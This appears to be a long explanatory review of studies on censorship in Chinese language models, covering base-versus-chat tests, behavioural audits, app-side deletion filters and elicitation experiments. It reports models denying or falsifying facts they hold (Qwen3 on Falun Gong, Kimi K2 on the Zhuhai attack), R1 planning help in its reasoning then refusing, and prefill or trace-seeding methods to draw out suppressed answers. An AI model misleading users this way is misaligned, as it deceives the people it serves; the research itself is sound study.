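The most direct test is to ask a base model. Qwen3.5-9B-Base, the pretrained version of an early-2026 Alibaba model, gives accurate answers on sensitive subjects when it completes plain text, so Alibaba can't have removed all accounts of those subjects from the pretraining data. The post-trained version, Qwen3.5-9B, starts from the same knowledge.

The same base model leans toward the official line on some topics when researchers put the question inside the chat template. This is odd, since a base model supposedly hasn't been trained as an assistant.

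One explanation is that the pretraining data contains conversations with chatbots, which people post online in large numbers. Stanford CRFM quotes DeepSeek's admission that some web pages in the data for V3-Base contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek states that it did not add synthetic data to that corpus on purpose. Answers from Chinese chatbots that repeat the official line could get into a crawl in the same way. But people usually post only the text of a conversation, without the template's special markers, so this explains a general leaning toward official answers in dialogue better than one that depends on Qwen's own markers.

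Developers may also add such text deliberately. According to its Qwen3 report, Alibaba used earlier Qwen models to write trillions of tokens of textbooks, questions and answers, and instructions for pretraining. Those earlier models had learned to give answers that are acceptable in China, so the new base model could have picked up some of their political tendencies from this text. If Alibaba did the same for Qwen3.5 and put some of the examples in the chat template, the base model would have learned to associate the template with the official line. This is the simplest explanation, but it is a guess.

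A base model might also lean this way without having seen any such conversations, because the web contains many articles about Chinese chatbots that repeat the government's position or refuse to discuss Tiananmen. If a template marks the next passage as an answer from a Chinese company's assistant, the model might write what such an assistant would write. The official answer would then come from its knowledge of chatbots rather than a political leaning.

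Researchers could separate these explanations by asking the same questions in Qwen's chat template, in Meta's template and as a plain interview. If only Qwen's template brings out the official line, the base model has probably trained on text in that template. If all three formats do, chatbot transcripts or imitation would be more likely explanations. Researchers could also change who is being interviewed. If the model is imitating a character, an interview with an unnamed historian should bring out less of the official line than one with a Chinese AI assistant.

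Whatever the cause, the finding complicates comparisons between base and chat models. Suppose (with invented numbers) that a base model answers accurately 80% of the time in plain text and 50% in the template, while the chat model answers accurately 10% of the time in the template. Someone who compared the base model in plain text with the chat model in the template would attribute a 70-point drop to post-training. But changing the format lowers the base model's accuracy by 30 points, so only 40 are left for post-training. A fair comparison needs both models in both formats. Looking for differences inside the two models also helps, since similar answers can have different causes.

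If developers add chat-style examples to pretraining, some political training has already happened by the time they release the base model, so "before post-training" is a less clear-cut stage than it sounds. The base model's plain-text answers are still useful because they show that the facts were in the data. Its answers in the chat template are poor evidence of what it leaned toward before anyone tried to influence it.

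### Which models learned the facts

Few published tests examine other Chinese base models on these subjects, so for most models the evidence comes from their chat versions. A chat model that gives a detailed and accurate account of a censored event presumably learned it in pretraining, because a developer who wants to suppress the account has no reason to teach it in post-training. Qwen3 models sometimes answer correctly about Falun Gong and the Tiananmen protests, so Alibaba didn't remove all of this material from their data either. Zhipu's GLM-Z1, which answered Frank accurately in English, must also have learned the facts, at least from English text.

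DeepSeek's case is harder to judge. The V2 report suggests that the company once filtered out some disputed material, but no comparable account shows whether it still does. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025), an audit of DeepSeek, does not determine whether the suppression comes from the training corpus, from fine-tuning or from later filtering. Accurate answers from DeepSeek's chat models would show that the training data covered the events they describe, but wrong answers would not show that the data left those events out.

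For well-known events, the assumption holds for the Qwen models and for GLM-Z1. Foreign accounts of 1989 are so numerous, in so many languages, that a filter would need to be nearly perfect to keep them all out. The assumption is much less safe for a local protest or the arrest of a little-known lawyer, which may be described on only a few dozen pages, most of them in Chinese. Censors may have deleted those pages, or a keyword filter may have removed any that remained. A chat model's failure to describe such a case is poor evidence of overriding unless its base model can describe it.

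The idea that these models started with a neutral or critical view of the Chinese government has less support. A base model may well lean toward the government in Chinese and against it in English, because its training text in the two languages would have differed in the same way.

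## What behavioural audits have measured

In a behavioural audit, researchers send a chat model a fixed list of questions and score its answers, without examining its training data or weights. Anyone with access to a chatbot can run one, so audits cover far more models than tests on base models. They can show how often a model refuses or gives the official line, and in which circumstances. They are much worse at showing why, because behaviour learned in post-training, a slant from pretraining and a filter on the company's servers can each produce the same answer.

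### Chinese and other models on the same questions

Pan and Xu's *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026) is the most detailed comparison by country of origin. They wrote 145 requests for basic information about a person, event, law or organisation. The subjects came from posts that censors had removed from Chinese social media, Human Rights Watch's reports on China, and Chinese Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked individually. They put the requests to four Chinese and five American models, in most cases 100 times each.

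When prompted in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek about 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and Zhipu's ChatGLM 10%. No American model refused more than 2.8% of the time. BaiChuan most often refused questions about democratic movements, including the 1989 protests, followed by ethnic issues such as Tibet. It seldom refused questions about national leaders.

These rates may be higher than an ordinary user would see. Each conversation contained the whole list of questions in random order, so a harmless one about a charity law usually followed dozens about dissidents and crackdowns.

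Pan and Xu also counted answers as completely inaccurate if they left out the key facts. An answer about the journalist Gao Yu, for example, had to mention her profession and her arrest. DeepSeek failed this test about 22% of the time and the American models 6% to 10%. But BaiChuan and ChatGLM failed about 8% of the time, no worse than the American models. Answer length is even weaker evidence, since DeepSeek's answers, excluding refusals, averaged about 400 characters, roughly the same as GPT-4's, according to the paper's supplement.

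Some of the wrong answers look like ignorance and others like evasion. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize winner who died in Chinese custody, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons. A model that had never learned who Liu was might invent such an answer. When asked about the democracy activist Wei Jingsheng, a Chinese model replied that no official information in China identified him as one, and added that everyone should obey the law. This reply sounds much more like a trained response.

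The models and questions are all fairly old. Three of the four Chinese models date from 2023 and the fourth from early 2025, and Pan and Xu wrote the questions in June 2023.

A newer benchmark supports this. In September 2026 the German company Aleph Alpha published results for 967 hand-picked questions on subjects that are sensitive in China. Jarvis AI's *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026), a Czech report on the benchmark, gives the main figures. Six models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot gave balanced answers to between 17% and 41% of the questions, compared with 92% for Mistral Small, a French model, and 70% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. Anthropic does not have to satisfy a Chinese regulator, so a model can evidently score well below 100% on this test for reasons unrelated to the Chinese government.

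Aleph Alpha sells AI to governments and companies that want an alternative to foreign suppliers, so it gains if Chinese models look bad. Interpretic AI, which also has something to sell, measured censorship in Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B in October 2026 and then released a version of the model with the censorship removed. No independent group had replicated its measurements by 1 November, according to *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026).

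### Could training data explain the gap?

Chinese models might refuse more often than American ones because their developers trained them to, or because they learned from censored text. Pan and Xu tried to separate these explanations by asking the same questions in both Chinese and English. They reasoned that if Chinese text were responsible, the models should refuse more in Chinese. All the models did, including the American ones, but the difference between languages was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and American models. Pan and Xu conclude that training data cannot explain the whole gap.

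They are probably right about refusals, but the language comparison is weak evidence for that. What a model learns in one language carries over to others, as it partly did when researchers retrained Llama 2 on scripted Chinese news. A model that learned mainly from Chinese text could therefore have a similar slant in both languages without any political post-training.

A small language gap can also mean that a model gives the official line almost everywhere. DeepSeek V4 Pro has a small gap because its English answers are strongly pro-China, according to *Model Audit*, an online comparison of commercial models. In English it described China's legal system as "fundamentally fair and just". The gap would be equally small whether DeepSeek taught the model this view in post-training or the model absorbed it from newspapers.

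Pan and Xu's other test used 30 of the questions they considered less sensitive, on subjects such as Xi Jinping, the Great Famine and George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. The gap between Chinese and American models was much smaller on these questions. This is good evidence against general causes, such as weaker technology or customers with different tastes, which should affect every subject. It is weaker evidence against the training-data explanation, because Pan and Xu checked that each subject was available on Baidu, a censored search engine, so these are the subjects that censored training text would cover best.

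The high refusal rates are good evidence of deliberate control, because models seldom learn to decline from pretraining text. The American models must also have known little about some of the village protests on the list, yet they hardly ever refused. DeepSeek's high rate of wrong answers is weaker evidence, since it could come partly from gaps in its data.

Pan and Xu also note that ChatGLM, which refused least, was the only Chinese model in the study released before the Interim Measures took effect in August 2023. This is only suggestive, since it rests on a single early model. ChatGLM also came out of a university, which may have affected how its developers trained it.

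### Matched questions and unstable results

Frank's 32 matched pairs of Chinese and Western questions allow each model to serve as its own comparison. The questions covered eight topics in four tones, from neutral to provocative.

Frank screened 46 models from 28 developers through OpenRouter, and 38 of them returned enough answers to score. Baidu's Ernie and Qwen3-8B had the largest gaps, each censoring the Chinese questions 74 percentage points more often than the parallel questions. Amazon's Nova, an American model, came next at 38 points, followed by a model from the Chinese company Meituan at 21. Twenty-nine of the 38 models, including some Chinese ones, had gaps within 10 points of zero.

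An earlier run with only eight questions had given very different results.

| Model | Gap with 8 questions | Gap with 32 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot's Kimi-K2 | +88 points | +9 points |
| DeepSeek v3-0324 | +75 points | −3 points |
| MiniMax | +61 points | 0 points |
| Baidu's Ernie | −50 points | +74 points |

Frank attributes the difference between the two runs to the first run's small sample, since with eight questions a single changed answer moves the result by 12.5 points. But sample size can't be the whole explanation if the first eight questions were among the 32 in the second run. Ernie's first score of −50 means that it censored four more of the Western questions than of the Chinese ones. Even if it had then censored all 24 new Chinese questions and none of their Western parallels, its final gap would have been 20 out of 32, or about 63 points, and Frank reports 74. Either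 the first run used different questions, or Ernie's answers or their scoring changed between runs.

It is also unclear how comparable these figures are with Pan and Xu's refusal rates. When Frank ran Qwen3-8B locally, it refused only 12.5% of the English questions, far below the 74-point gap in the screen. The screen presumably also counted some official framing as censorship.

Country of origin is an imperfect guide in the newer data too. In *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, Ozerov (2026) found South Korea's Solar Pro 4 more pro-China than several Chinese models, and a Solar model was also one of four models with gaps of 10 to 20 points in Frank's screen. One possible cause is training on Chinese models' outputs. Aleph Alpha found the official line in 17% of answers from Nvidia's Nemotron Cascade 2, and links this to about 3,500 training examples made with DeepSeek and Qwen models, out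 of 9.3 million. Jarvis AI points out that this link is Aleph Alpha's interpretation. If it is right, some of the non-Chinese models that researchers use for comparison have also learned part of the official line, which makes the measured gap too small.

### Language and tone

Zhipu's GLM-Z1 answered all of Frank's sensitive questions accurately in English but refused three or four of the 16 Chinese ones (Frank gives both counts). This looks like the clearest case of a model that has the facts but withholds them in one language.

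But Microsoft's Phi-4-mini has the same refusal figures as GLM-Z1, none in English and three or four in Chinese. Its Chinese refusals were probably due to tone, since it tends to refuse provocative wording and Frank translated only the accusatory and provocative versions of the questions into Chinese. The Chinese models that refused in English did so even for a neutral question about what happened at Tiananmen. When GLM-Z1 and Phi-4-mini did answer in Chinese, GLM-Z1 kept closer to the official line, averaging 3.75 against Phi-4-mini's 1.83 on Frank's five-point scale, where 5 is pure official line.

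Tone also complicates the result for Qwen3-8B, which refused 4 of the 32 English questions (12.5%) and 4 of the 16 Chinese ones (25%). If all four English refusals were to questions in the harsher half of the English list, the model refused comparable questions equally often in both languages.

GLM-Z1's refusals are therefore weak evidence of a political rule that applies only in Chinese. Frank would need to ask the neutral versions in Chinese to confirm such a rule.

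### Current models in different settings

Ozerov's audit, published in October 2026 by the testing company Vals AI, covers many of the latest models. It used hundreds of open-ended questions, some factual, some asking for an opinion and some about what governments should do. Each answer got a score between −1 (least pro-China) and +1 (most pro-China). An answer counted as pro-China if it agreed with China's official position, described China's government favourably by liberal-democratic standards, or supported state authority in general.

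This definition puts knowledge and disposition into one number, so a change in the score doesn't reveal which of them changed.

Despite that limitation, the audit is the best available evidence on how much current models' answers depend on context. Ozerov asked the questions in English, Russian, Spanish, and Chinese in both simplified and traditional characters. Most models, American as well as Chinese, were more favourable to China in simplified Chinese than in English, Russian or Spanish, but the differences were much larger in the Chinese models. Answers were slightly less favourable in traditional characters, used mainly in Taiwan and Hong Kong, than in simplified ones.

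Ozerov suspected that models use the user's language to guess what point of view the user expects. To test this, he told models in a hidden instruction that they were running inside a company in the United States, mainland China, Russia or Taiwan. Some models gave more favourable answers about China when the company was Chinese than when it was American. Telling models that they were in the United States generally made them less pro-China.

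The results also changed, in some cases substantially, when Ozerov required structured yes-or-no answers. The models' visible reasoning then mentioned much more often which answer seemed to be expected, so a yes-or-no survey may partly measure a model's guess about the test. Answer format also affected the small difference between simplified and traditional characters, which was much stronger in a multiple-choice version.

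Ozerov also ran the Chinese models as coding agents, using two systems that let a model work through a task in steps and run commands: Pi and one from DeepSeek. The models typically refused less in this setting and endorsed official positions less often.

Not every current Chinese model follows the official line in ordinary chat. When asked in English whether China violates human rights, Zhipu's GLM-5.3 Flash answered yes and referred to evidence from the United Nations and others.

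### Why context dependence favours masking

For facts the matter is simple, since GLM-Z1's accurate English answers rule out overriding for the events they describe.

Dispositions are harder to assess. If post-training masks an earlier leaning without changing it, that would explain why a Chinese model becomes more critical in English or when it works as a coding agent. Developers who write most of their political training examples as chat exchanges in Chinese would produce a habit that is strongest in Chinese chat, and the earlier leaning would still shape answers elsewhere.

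There are at least two other explanations. The base model may already have leaned different ways in Chinese and English, or the model may adapt to its supposed audience, as Ozerov suggests. A model that criticises Beijing when writing for an American company and defends it when writing for a Chinese one may have no underlying leaning. In that case, the critical answer is no closer to the model's original view than the official one.

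The American models also shift with language, though no one trained them to please Beijing, so some of the shift in Chinese models probably doesn't come from such training either. Political post-training is an obvious possible explanation for the extra shift in Chinese models, but so is a larger share of official text in the Chinese part of the pretraining data.

Ozerov's design could help here because he varied the language and the stated country separately. Adaptation to the audience probably explains most of the difference between languages if naming a Chinese company makes a model's English answers as favourable as its Chinese ones, but probably doesn't if the Chinese answers stay favourable whatever country he names. Testing the base model in both languages would then show whether the remaining difference existed before post-training.

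Ozerov found a weaker official line in coding agents. Masking predicts this, because a coding agent's instructions are long, technical and usually in English, unlike the typical chat example. But the result could also have other causes. The English instructions may lead the model to infer that the user is foreign, and if an agent can search the web, a critical answer may come from a page it has just read.

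Consistent answers across languages don't prove that post-training went deep. DeepSeek V4 Pro praises China's political system in both Chinese and English. This could mean that DeepSeek overrode an earlier leaning, that the model never had a different leaning, or only that the company trained it in both languages.

### Refusal counts and AI judges

Pan and Xu detected refusals by searching short answers for phrases such as "sorry" and "I cannot". This method agreed with human and AI judgements more than 90% of the time, but refusals are now a small part of the censorship in most Chinese models. Ozerov found that most recent Chinese models other than DeepSeek's rarely refuse and often endorse the official position. Frank saw the same shift across successive Qwen models. DeepSeek's latest models still refuse often, and V4 Pro refused about two thirds of Aleph Alpha's questions.

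Auditors who score framing must also decide how to score refusals. Ozerov's results page lets readers count them as 0, count them as +1 or leave them out, and the choice can change a ranking. Suppose a model refuses two thirds of the questions and gives mixed answers, which score 0, to the rest. Its average is 0 if refusals count as 0 or are left out, but +0.67 if they count as +1. No option is obviously right, because a refusal keeps information from the user without telling them anything false.

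Combining different kinds of failure into one figure can hide differences between models. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, tested five Chinese models on ten false claims from state-affiliated media. The models repeated the claims or failed to correct them 60% of the time, according to The Decoder's *China exports state propaganda with low-cost open source AI models*. A model that affirms a false claim and one that changes the subject both count towards the 60%, but they may have been trained quite differently.

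Scoring thousands of long answers by hand is expensive, so auditors often use another AI model as the judge. To test how well this works, Frank had a person and three AI models sort 96 answers, all from models with altered internals, into eight categories. They mostly agreed on whether an answer was a refusal or an invention, but disagreed about evasion. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled 43 answers as politically evasive, and the human rater agreed on only 14. The person classed about half of the other 29 as partly factual and a fifth as simply accurate.

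Gemini's mistakes as a judge were concentrated on vague and incomplete answers, which small models give more often because they know less. A small model could therefore appear more propagandistic than a large one with the same political training. This could change how the models rank, whereas a judge that was equally harsh on every model would still rank them correctly. The topic also mattered, since the judges nearly always agreed on answers about Tiananmen but often split on answers about Uyghurs.

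Gemini also scored the answers for official framing on a five-point scale. Every model scored about 1, the neutral end, on the Western parallels. This is weak evidence that the judge was fair, because an answer about Kent State contains hardly anything that a judge could identify, rightly or wrongly, as a Communist Party talking point. The newest Qwen models scored a perfect 5.00, but no human has confirmed that score, and two of the 16 answers from the larger model were short stock replies that Gemini also tagged as resembling refusals.

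Frank's hand-coded results are more robust. Human reviewers found propaganda in 94% of Qwen2.5-7B's Chinese answers and 78% of those from a small DeepSeek-R1 model. They found none in the answers of Zhipu's GLM-4-9B, 88% of which were accurate. Differences this large would remain even if raters disagreed about many answers. The results also show how much two Chinese companies' models can differ under the same rules.

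Frank tried 20 AI models as judges and found that several refused to classify answers about sensitive Chinese topics. In one developer's series, one generation did the task, the next refused, and the one after that did it.

### Closed models and other governments

Pan and Xu sent their questions through APIs, but they also tested the companies' websites by hand and found further controls there. Certain questions made Ernie Bot suggest a new topic and erase the whole conversation, which software outside the model can easily do. In a more ambiguous case, DeepSeek refused to give travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, possibly because a nearby rock inscription praises Mao Zedong. The refusal could have come from a crude keyword filter or from a model that had learned to avoid anything connected with Mao.

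With closed weights, researchers can't settle this by running the model without its filters or chat template, testing the base model, examining the activations or retraining the model. The company can replace the model or its hidden instructions at any time, so a second audit may not test the same system as the first.

This is a particular problem for assistants that people can reach only through a company's app or API, which is how most Russians use Yandex's Alice. Suppose such an assistant described the 2022 killings of civilians in Bucha, Ukraine, accurately in English and called them staged in Russian, as Russia's government does. The English answer would show that the service had access to the facts, but if the app can search the web, the model itself might never have learned them. The Russian answer might come from post-training, a hidden instruction or state media in the search results.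 An auditor could narrow down these explanations by turning off web search, if the company allows it, and asking about matched events in other wars.

Evidence on assistants aligned with governments other than China's is much thinner. Much of the attention from European security bodies has also gone to Chinese models. Estonia's foreign intelligence service tested DeepSeek on questions about Estonian security and reported that it "conceals key information and inserts Chinese propaganda". CEPA, a think tank on European policy, lists this test as one of three recent European assessments of Chinese models, with an audit by the non-profit Policy Genome and a study funded by Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency. Ozerov's Russian-language questions don't provide the missing evidence, because they were about China and he put them to Chinese, American and other foreign models. It is therefore unclear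 whether the patterns in Chinese models, such as the move from refusals to official framing, also occur in models that other governments control.

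## Cases where the suppressed answer came out

Audits measure how a model usually answers, but a single frank answer can be more informative if neither the prompt nor a web search supplied the facts. Leakage is suppressed content appearing in ordinary use or in a model's visible reasoning. Elicitation is a deliberate attempt to draw it out. The two overlap because most people who noticed leaks were looking for them.

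### Answers that vanish from the screen

When Fortune (2025) asked DeepSeek's app about the historical significance of Tiananmen Square, the app started writing about the massacre, then deleted the text and apologised that the subject was beyond its scope. DW saw the app delete an answer about Taiwan within seconds, even though the deleted text included the non-dissident point that Taiwan is not widely recognised as a sovereign state.

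A language model can only add text, so separate software must have deleted these answers. Reporters Without Borders' *Controlling information in the age of AI* describes what happened when the organisation asked DeepSeek to list Chinese Nobel laureates. Several scientists' names appeared, but the whole answer vanished as the app began to write "Liu…", for Liu Xiaobo. Liu is one of the most common surnames in China, so the software probably matched the full name before the app could display it.

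The filters are also erratic. In Ars Technica's *The questions the Chinese government doesn’t want DeepSeek AI to answer*, the app broke off one reply mid-reasoning, then answered the same question in full in a new chat. A model's wording varies between attempts, so the second reply may have avoided whatever triggered the filter. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), an AI agent was writing an English summary of research on DeepSeek's censorship when its reply stopped mid-sentence. A stock refusal in Chinese followed, then an "unknown error". The error suggests that the service running the model cut the reply off.

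A deleted answer shows that post-training did not stop the model from writing it on that occasion. It is poor evidence of what the weights contain, because the user may not know what hidden instructions or search results the app gave the model.

The source of a stock answer is harder to identify than the source of a deletion. Reporters Without Borders asked DeepSeek twice why the journalist Zhang Zhan was in prison and got two nearly identical replies, which the organization thought might come from an official database. But a model can also learn to produce stock text, and *R1dacted* (Naseh, Chaudhari et al., 2025) found the same kind of reply in the version of DeepSeek-R1 that anyone can download.

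In an early test that seemed to get around the filter, Fortune ran a small version of R1 on a laptop, and it answered questions about the Tiananmen massacre and the suppression of Uyghurs. It did not answer when asked whether Xi Jinping had done anything bad, though it answered the same question about Donald Trump. But DeepSeek made its small versions by training other companies' models on R1's outputs. The facts about Tiananmen could have come from those models' original pretraining, so the test is not evidence of what R1 itself would write without a filter.

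### Reasoning that goes further than the answer

Reasoning models such as R1 write a reasoning trace before they answer, and users can often read it. If the trace contains something the answer leaves out, the model must have produced it and then dropped it.

*Information Suppression in Large Language Models* tested this on 646 topics from articles that Chinese censors had removed and the news site China Digital Times had archived. In February and March 2025, the researchers used DeepSeek's API to ask R1 in Chinese to comment on each topic. They did the same for 20 subjects unrelated to China, such as the 2021 Suez Canal blockage. For each reply, they counted how many of the topic's words appeared in the trace and how many in the answer.

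Twelve topics (1.9%) got only an error message or a blank. For another 72 (about 11%), the trace contained at least one of the topic's words but the answer contained none. This happened most often with legal institutions, politics and historical events, and never with the 20 comparison subjects.

The measure is crude because a trace usually begins by restating the question, so it can contain the topic's words before the model has recalled anything about it. The 72 cases are good evidence that R1 recognised the subject and then avoided it, but much weaker evidence that it had the facts.

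The researchers also gave each trace to another DeepSeek model, V3, and treated V3's reply as the answer R1 should have given. In replies about specific events, V3 used the word "transparency" in 52 cases where R1 did not. But R1 omitted bland words that V3 used, such as "dimension" and "core", even more often, so part of the difference may only be in writing style.

*Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (CrowdStrike, 2025) reports a clearer case of a model planning one thing and answering another. CrowdStrike, an American security company, ran the full R1 model without DeepSeek's app or API and asked it to write code for various customers. When the customer was Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, R1 refused 45% of the time. In the traces behind these refusals, R1 planned the work in detail, often with snippets of code, and then answered with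 a one-line refusal. In some traces, it noted that helping the group "might be against policies" and carried on planning.

No outside filter can explain the refusal. The model wrote all of the reasoning itself and had decided there to help, but it still refused. The traces contain ordinary programming, so they show a suppressed ability to help rather than a suppressed fact. CrowdStrike doesn't report how many refusals followed this pattern, and Lawfare suspects that CrowdStrike's report may focus on the most egregious results.

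A model may show no reasoning on the most sensitive subjects. Naseh and colleagues collected about 10,030 English prompts that R1 censored and three other models accepted. R1 left the trace empty every time, giving a stock answer favourable to China in 97.3% of cases and refusing in the other 2.7%. The empty traces are partly a matter of definition, since both of the researchers' categories of censorship require an empty trace. But they also wrote 30 new questions on each of 96 topics, and R1 censored all 30 on 66 of those topics.

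This is hard to reconcile with the audit of 646 topics, in which every prompt that got past the initial blocks produced a trace mentioning the topic. The audit used DeepSeek's API and prompts requesting comments on broad subjects, and either choice might explain part of the difference.

Deflections that appeal to Chinese law can also follow an empty reasoning trace. In an example from *Steering the CensorShip* (2025), a small R1 model was asked to explain how to propose direct elections in China. It wrote no reasoning, then answered that any constitutional amendment must follow legal procedures and go to the National People's Congress. An answer like this offers a reason for the deflection, but it is not evidence that the model weighed the law before deflecting.

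An empty trace does not seem to cause refusals by itself. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) studied R1-70B, a Llama model that DeepSeek had retrained on R1's outputs. Nearly all of the model's refusals came with an empty trace, but when the researchers forced an empty trace on 100 harmless questions, it refused only three.

Even a large gap between trace and answer can wrongly suggest that the traces expose a hidden memory. In *Auditing Reasoning-Trace Memorization Claims after Unlearning with Head-Conditioned Canaries*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) trained a small R1 model to memorise facts about 60 invented authors and then to forget them. The second round of training penalised only the answers. Given the start of a memorised phrase, the model completed it in 83% of traces but only 60% of answers.

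They then replaced each trace with a short neutral sentence and left the weights alone. The share of answers with the phrase fell to 37%. When they repeated the experiment, the same replacement raised it to 100%. So the text before an answer can raise or lower how often the model reproduces something, and the size of the gap doesn't measure what the weights contain. A specific, correct detail in a trace is still good evidence that the weights contain it, provided the prompt didn't supply it.

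### DeepSeek-R1's list of forbidden topics

*Auditing AI Bias* (Rager and Bau, 2025), published in January 2025, days after R1's release, reported what looked like the model's own account of its political training. One trace referred to "finetuning knowledge" that barred sensitive topics and listed points R1 must never mention, starting with the 1989 protests, Falun Gong, and independence for Tibet, Taiwan, Hong Kong and Xinjiang. In Chinese the list was much broader, with five entries that covered any misconduct by the government or the Communist Party, including in historical events.

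Rager and Bau wrote the first words of this reasoning and let R1 continue. They probably wrote the sentence about fine-tuning too, since they attribute only the topics to R1, and the English and Chinese traces open with the same statement.

A serious objection is that these lists may not reflect what happened in R1's training. Once a trace introduces a list of forbidden topics, the most likely continuation is such a list. R1's training data must have included many articles about Chinese censorship, so the model could compile a list from those without any access to how it was trained. A model from a country with no such censorship could probably do the same. Rager and Bau caution that they don't understand the causal connection between the lists and the model's behaviour.

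The objection is weaker against their other experiment, in which they seeded the trace with a few words suggesting that R1 was familiar with the subject. R1 then described the students' and workers' demands, martial law, the army's attack and the later arrests, none of which appeared in the question or the seed. Anyone can check these details against independent histories, unlike a list of rules, which nobody outside DeepSeek can check against the training data.

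The best reply to the objection is to test the list against the model's behaviour. Rager and colleagues accept that a seed can carry the researcher's bias into the result, so they used seeded lists only to suggest topics. The model then wrote six requests for each topic and received them as ordinary prompts, with no seed. The researchers counted a topic as forbidden if the model failed at least half of its six requests.

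They first tried the method on Tulu 3, a model whose developers have published its safety training data. It found about five-sixths of the 36 topics that Tulu 3 had learned to refuse, though simply asking the model for a list found about three-quarters. With R1-70B, asking for a list turned up none of the topics that are sensitive in China, but the seeded lists turned up some. R1-70B also refused these topics in the separate test, while Llama 3.3, the model it was made from, did not.

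The test therefore confirms that the model refuses topics on these lists, but not that its explanation of the refusals is correct. A model could list Tibet as a censored topic because news reports describe it that way, and also refuse to discuss Tibet because of its training, without any link between the two. Rager and colleagues add that their method can't tell whether a developer intended a refusal or the model generalised it from other training. It is also unclear how firm the refusals are, since Naseh and colleagues found censorship in only 0.15% of answers from what appears to be the same 70B model.

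### Qwen3 on Falun Gong

*Test your interpretability techniques by de-censoring Chinese models* comes from MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. One of its authors, Arya, knew nothing about Falun Gong and tried to learn about it only by questioning a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, with web search off.

Qwen3 told a user that Falun Gong was a cult. When he asked for Western accounts, it questioned their reliability without describing them. It gave examples of members jailed for fraud and incitement, which the researchers regard as fabricated. When he pressed it for an honest view, it promised not to lie and then blamed the harm on Falun Gong itself. He came away believing that Falun Gong was a small, violent group whose members had faced ordinary prosecutions. According to the researchers, the movement had tens of millions of followers at its peak, and international investigations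 have documented torture and forced organ harvesting of its members.

The researchers used an AI agent that already knew the subject to question another Qwen3 model, with 32 billion parameters. They wanted to rule out the possibility that Qwen3 had simply learned the official account from its training data. After several refusals, the model described concerns about organ harvesting and named the China Tribunal, an independent panel that reported in 2019. The agent had raised organ harvesting first, so only the tribunal and its findings count as evidence of what the model had learned.

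This evidence is about the 32-billion-parameter model, not the one that misled Arya. But a longer transcript of his conversation shows that his model could also produce some of this information. When he asked what Falun Gong's websites claimed, it listed electric shocks, deaths in custody and organ harvesting, and dismissed them as unverified. The allegations had survived post-training, along with a strong tendency to reject them. The transcripts don't show whether Qwen3 would ever have judged them differently.

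### Kimi K2 on the Zhuhai attack

Arya could have checked Qwen3's answers in an encyclopedia. The MATS researchers also wanted a fact that the AI investigator could not already know, so they chose an attack in the southern Chinese city of Zhuhai. On 11 November 2024, Fan Weiqiu, aged 62, drove a car into people at a sports centre, killing 35 and injuring 43. China executed him on 20 January 2025.

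Moonshot's Kimi K2 first told the researchers that no credible report of such an attack existed. After a hint that a car was involved, it described one but misdated it to October and invented a stabbing. In a new conversation, it began with the official line that such cases don't reflect the state of society, then gave the right date and number of deaths. When asked what had happened to Fan, it insisted that there was no official news. The researchers gave up and concluded that it didn't have the information.

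An AI agent supplied the opening words of Kimi's replies, and Kimi completed them with Fan's name, his death sentence and the exact date of his execution. The death sentence would be easy to guess after a mass killing in China, but a date picked at random from the six months after the attack would be right only about once in 180 tries. When the agent went back to ordinary questions, Kimi again denied that the attack had happened.

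A model that remembers an event poorly should make mistakes that vary from one attempt to the next, even when it isn't avoiding the subject. Kimi also made such mistakes. It put the attack both in the morning and at 7:48 p.m. in one reply, and gave Fan's age as 42 or 43 in others. Denial is the better explanation when a model rejects an event outright in one context and, in another, gives precise, correct details that were not in the prompt. Kimi's reply in one test is no evidence of memory, because the agent had supplied nearly the whole story and Kimi repeated it, adding only a box truck and a marathon that weren't part of it.

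The MATS researchers attribute Kimi's behaviour to a mixture of censorship and imperfect recall, and they suspect that it was trained on little text from after June 2024. Asking Kimi about an equally obscure road accident from the same month would help to separate the two causes. If it recalled the accident reliably but kept denying the attack, poor recall could not explain the difference. The researchers don't report such a test.

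They also chose this transcript from many attempts, most of them less successful, and warn that the answers vary from run to run. The transcript shows that Kimi had the fact, but measuring how often such questioning succeeds would take controlled experiments.

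## Experiments that try to draw out suppressed facts

The main controlled test of whether suppressed facts survive post-training is the March 2026 study by Casademunt and colleagues. They asked censored models the same questions many times, with and without techniques meant to make the answers more truthful, and counted how many known facts the answers contained. None of the techniques involved giving the models those facts.

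### How the test works

The researchers had GPT-5.2 write 80 questions on each of 12 subjects, including Tiananmen, Tibet, Falun Gong, Covid and Xi Jinping. They told it to ask about well-known aspects of each subject and to avoid naming the subject where possible. Qwen3-32B then answered every question five times, and another AI model scored the answers for accuracy. The researchers kept the 100 questions with the lowest average scores, 90 for the test and 10 for choosing each technique's settings. Refusals scored in the middle of the scale, so this favoured questions that drew false answers over questions that Qwen3-32B always refused.

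The reference facts came from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini, which answered each question 20 times. GPT-5.2 split the answers into single claims, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash checked the claims. This produced more than 1,500 facts. One question is when Li Hongzhi, the founder of Falun Gong, left China and where he settled. Its reference facts include the year 1996 and the United States.

The second model in the main test was Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, a smaller model that also accepts images. Each model answered every question ten times, and Gemini judged whether each answer stated, omitted or contradicted each fact. The results cover both an average single answer and all ten answers together.

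With no technique applied, an average answer from Qwen3-32B stated 45% of the facts, and ten answers together stated 69%. For the smaller model, the figures were 14% and 26.5%. Asking repeatedly therefore recovers many of the facts, at least from the larger model. But an investigator who didn't already know the facts would have trouble using this method, because the ten answers contradicted 22% of the facts in the larger model and 44% in the smaller one. Refusals were a lesser problem, making up 6% of the larger model's answers and 18% of the smaller one's.

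### Which techniques worked

The table gives the share of facts that ten answers stated or contradicted. The remaining facts never came up.

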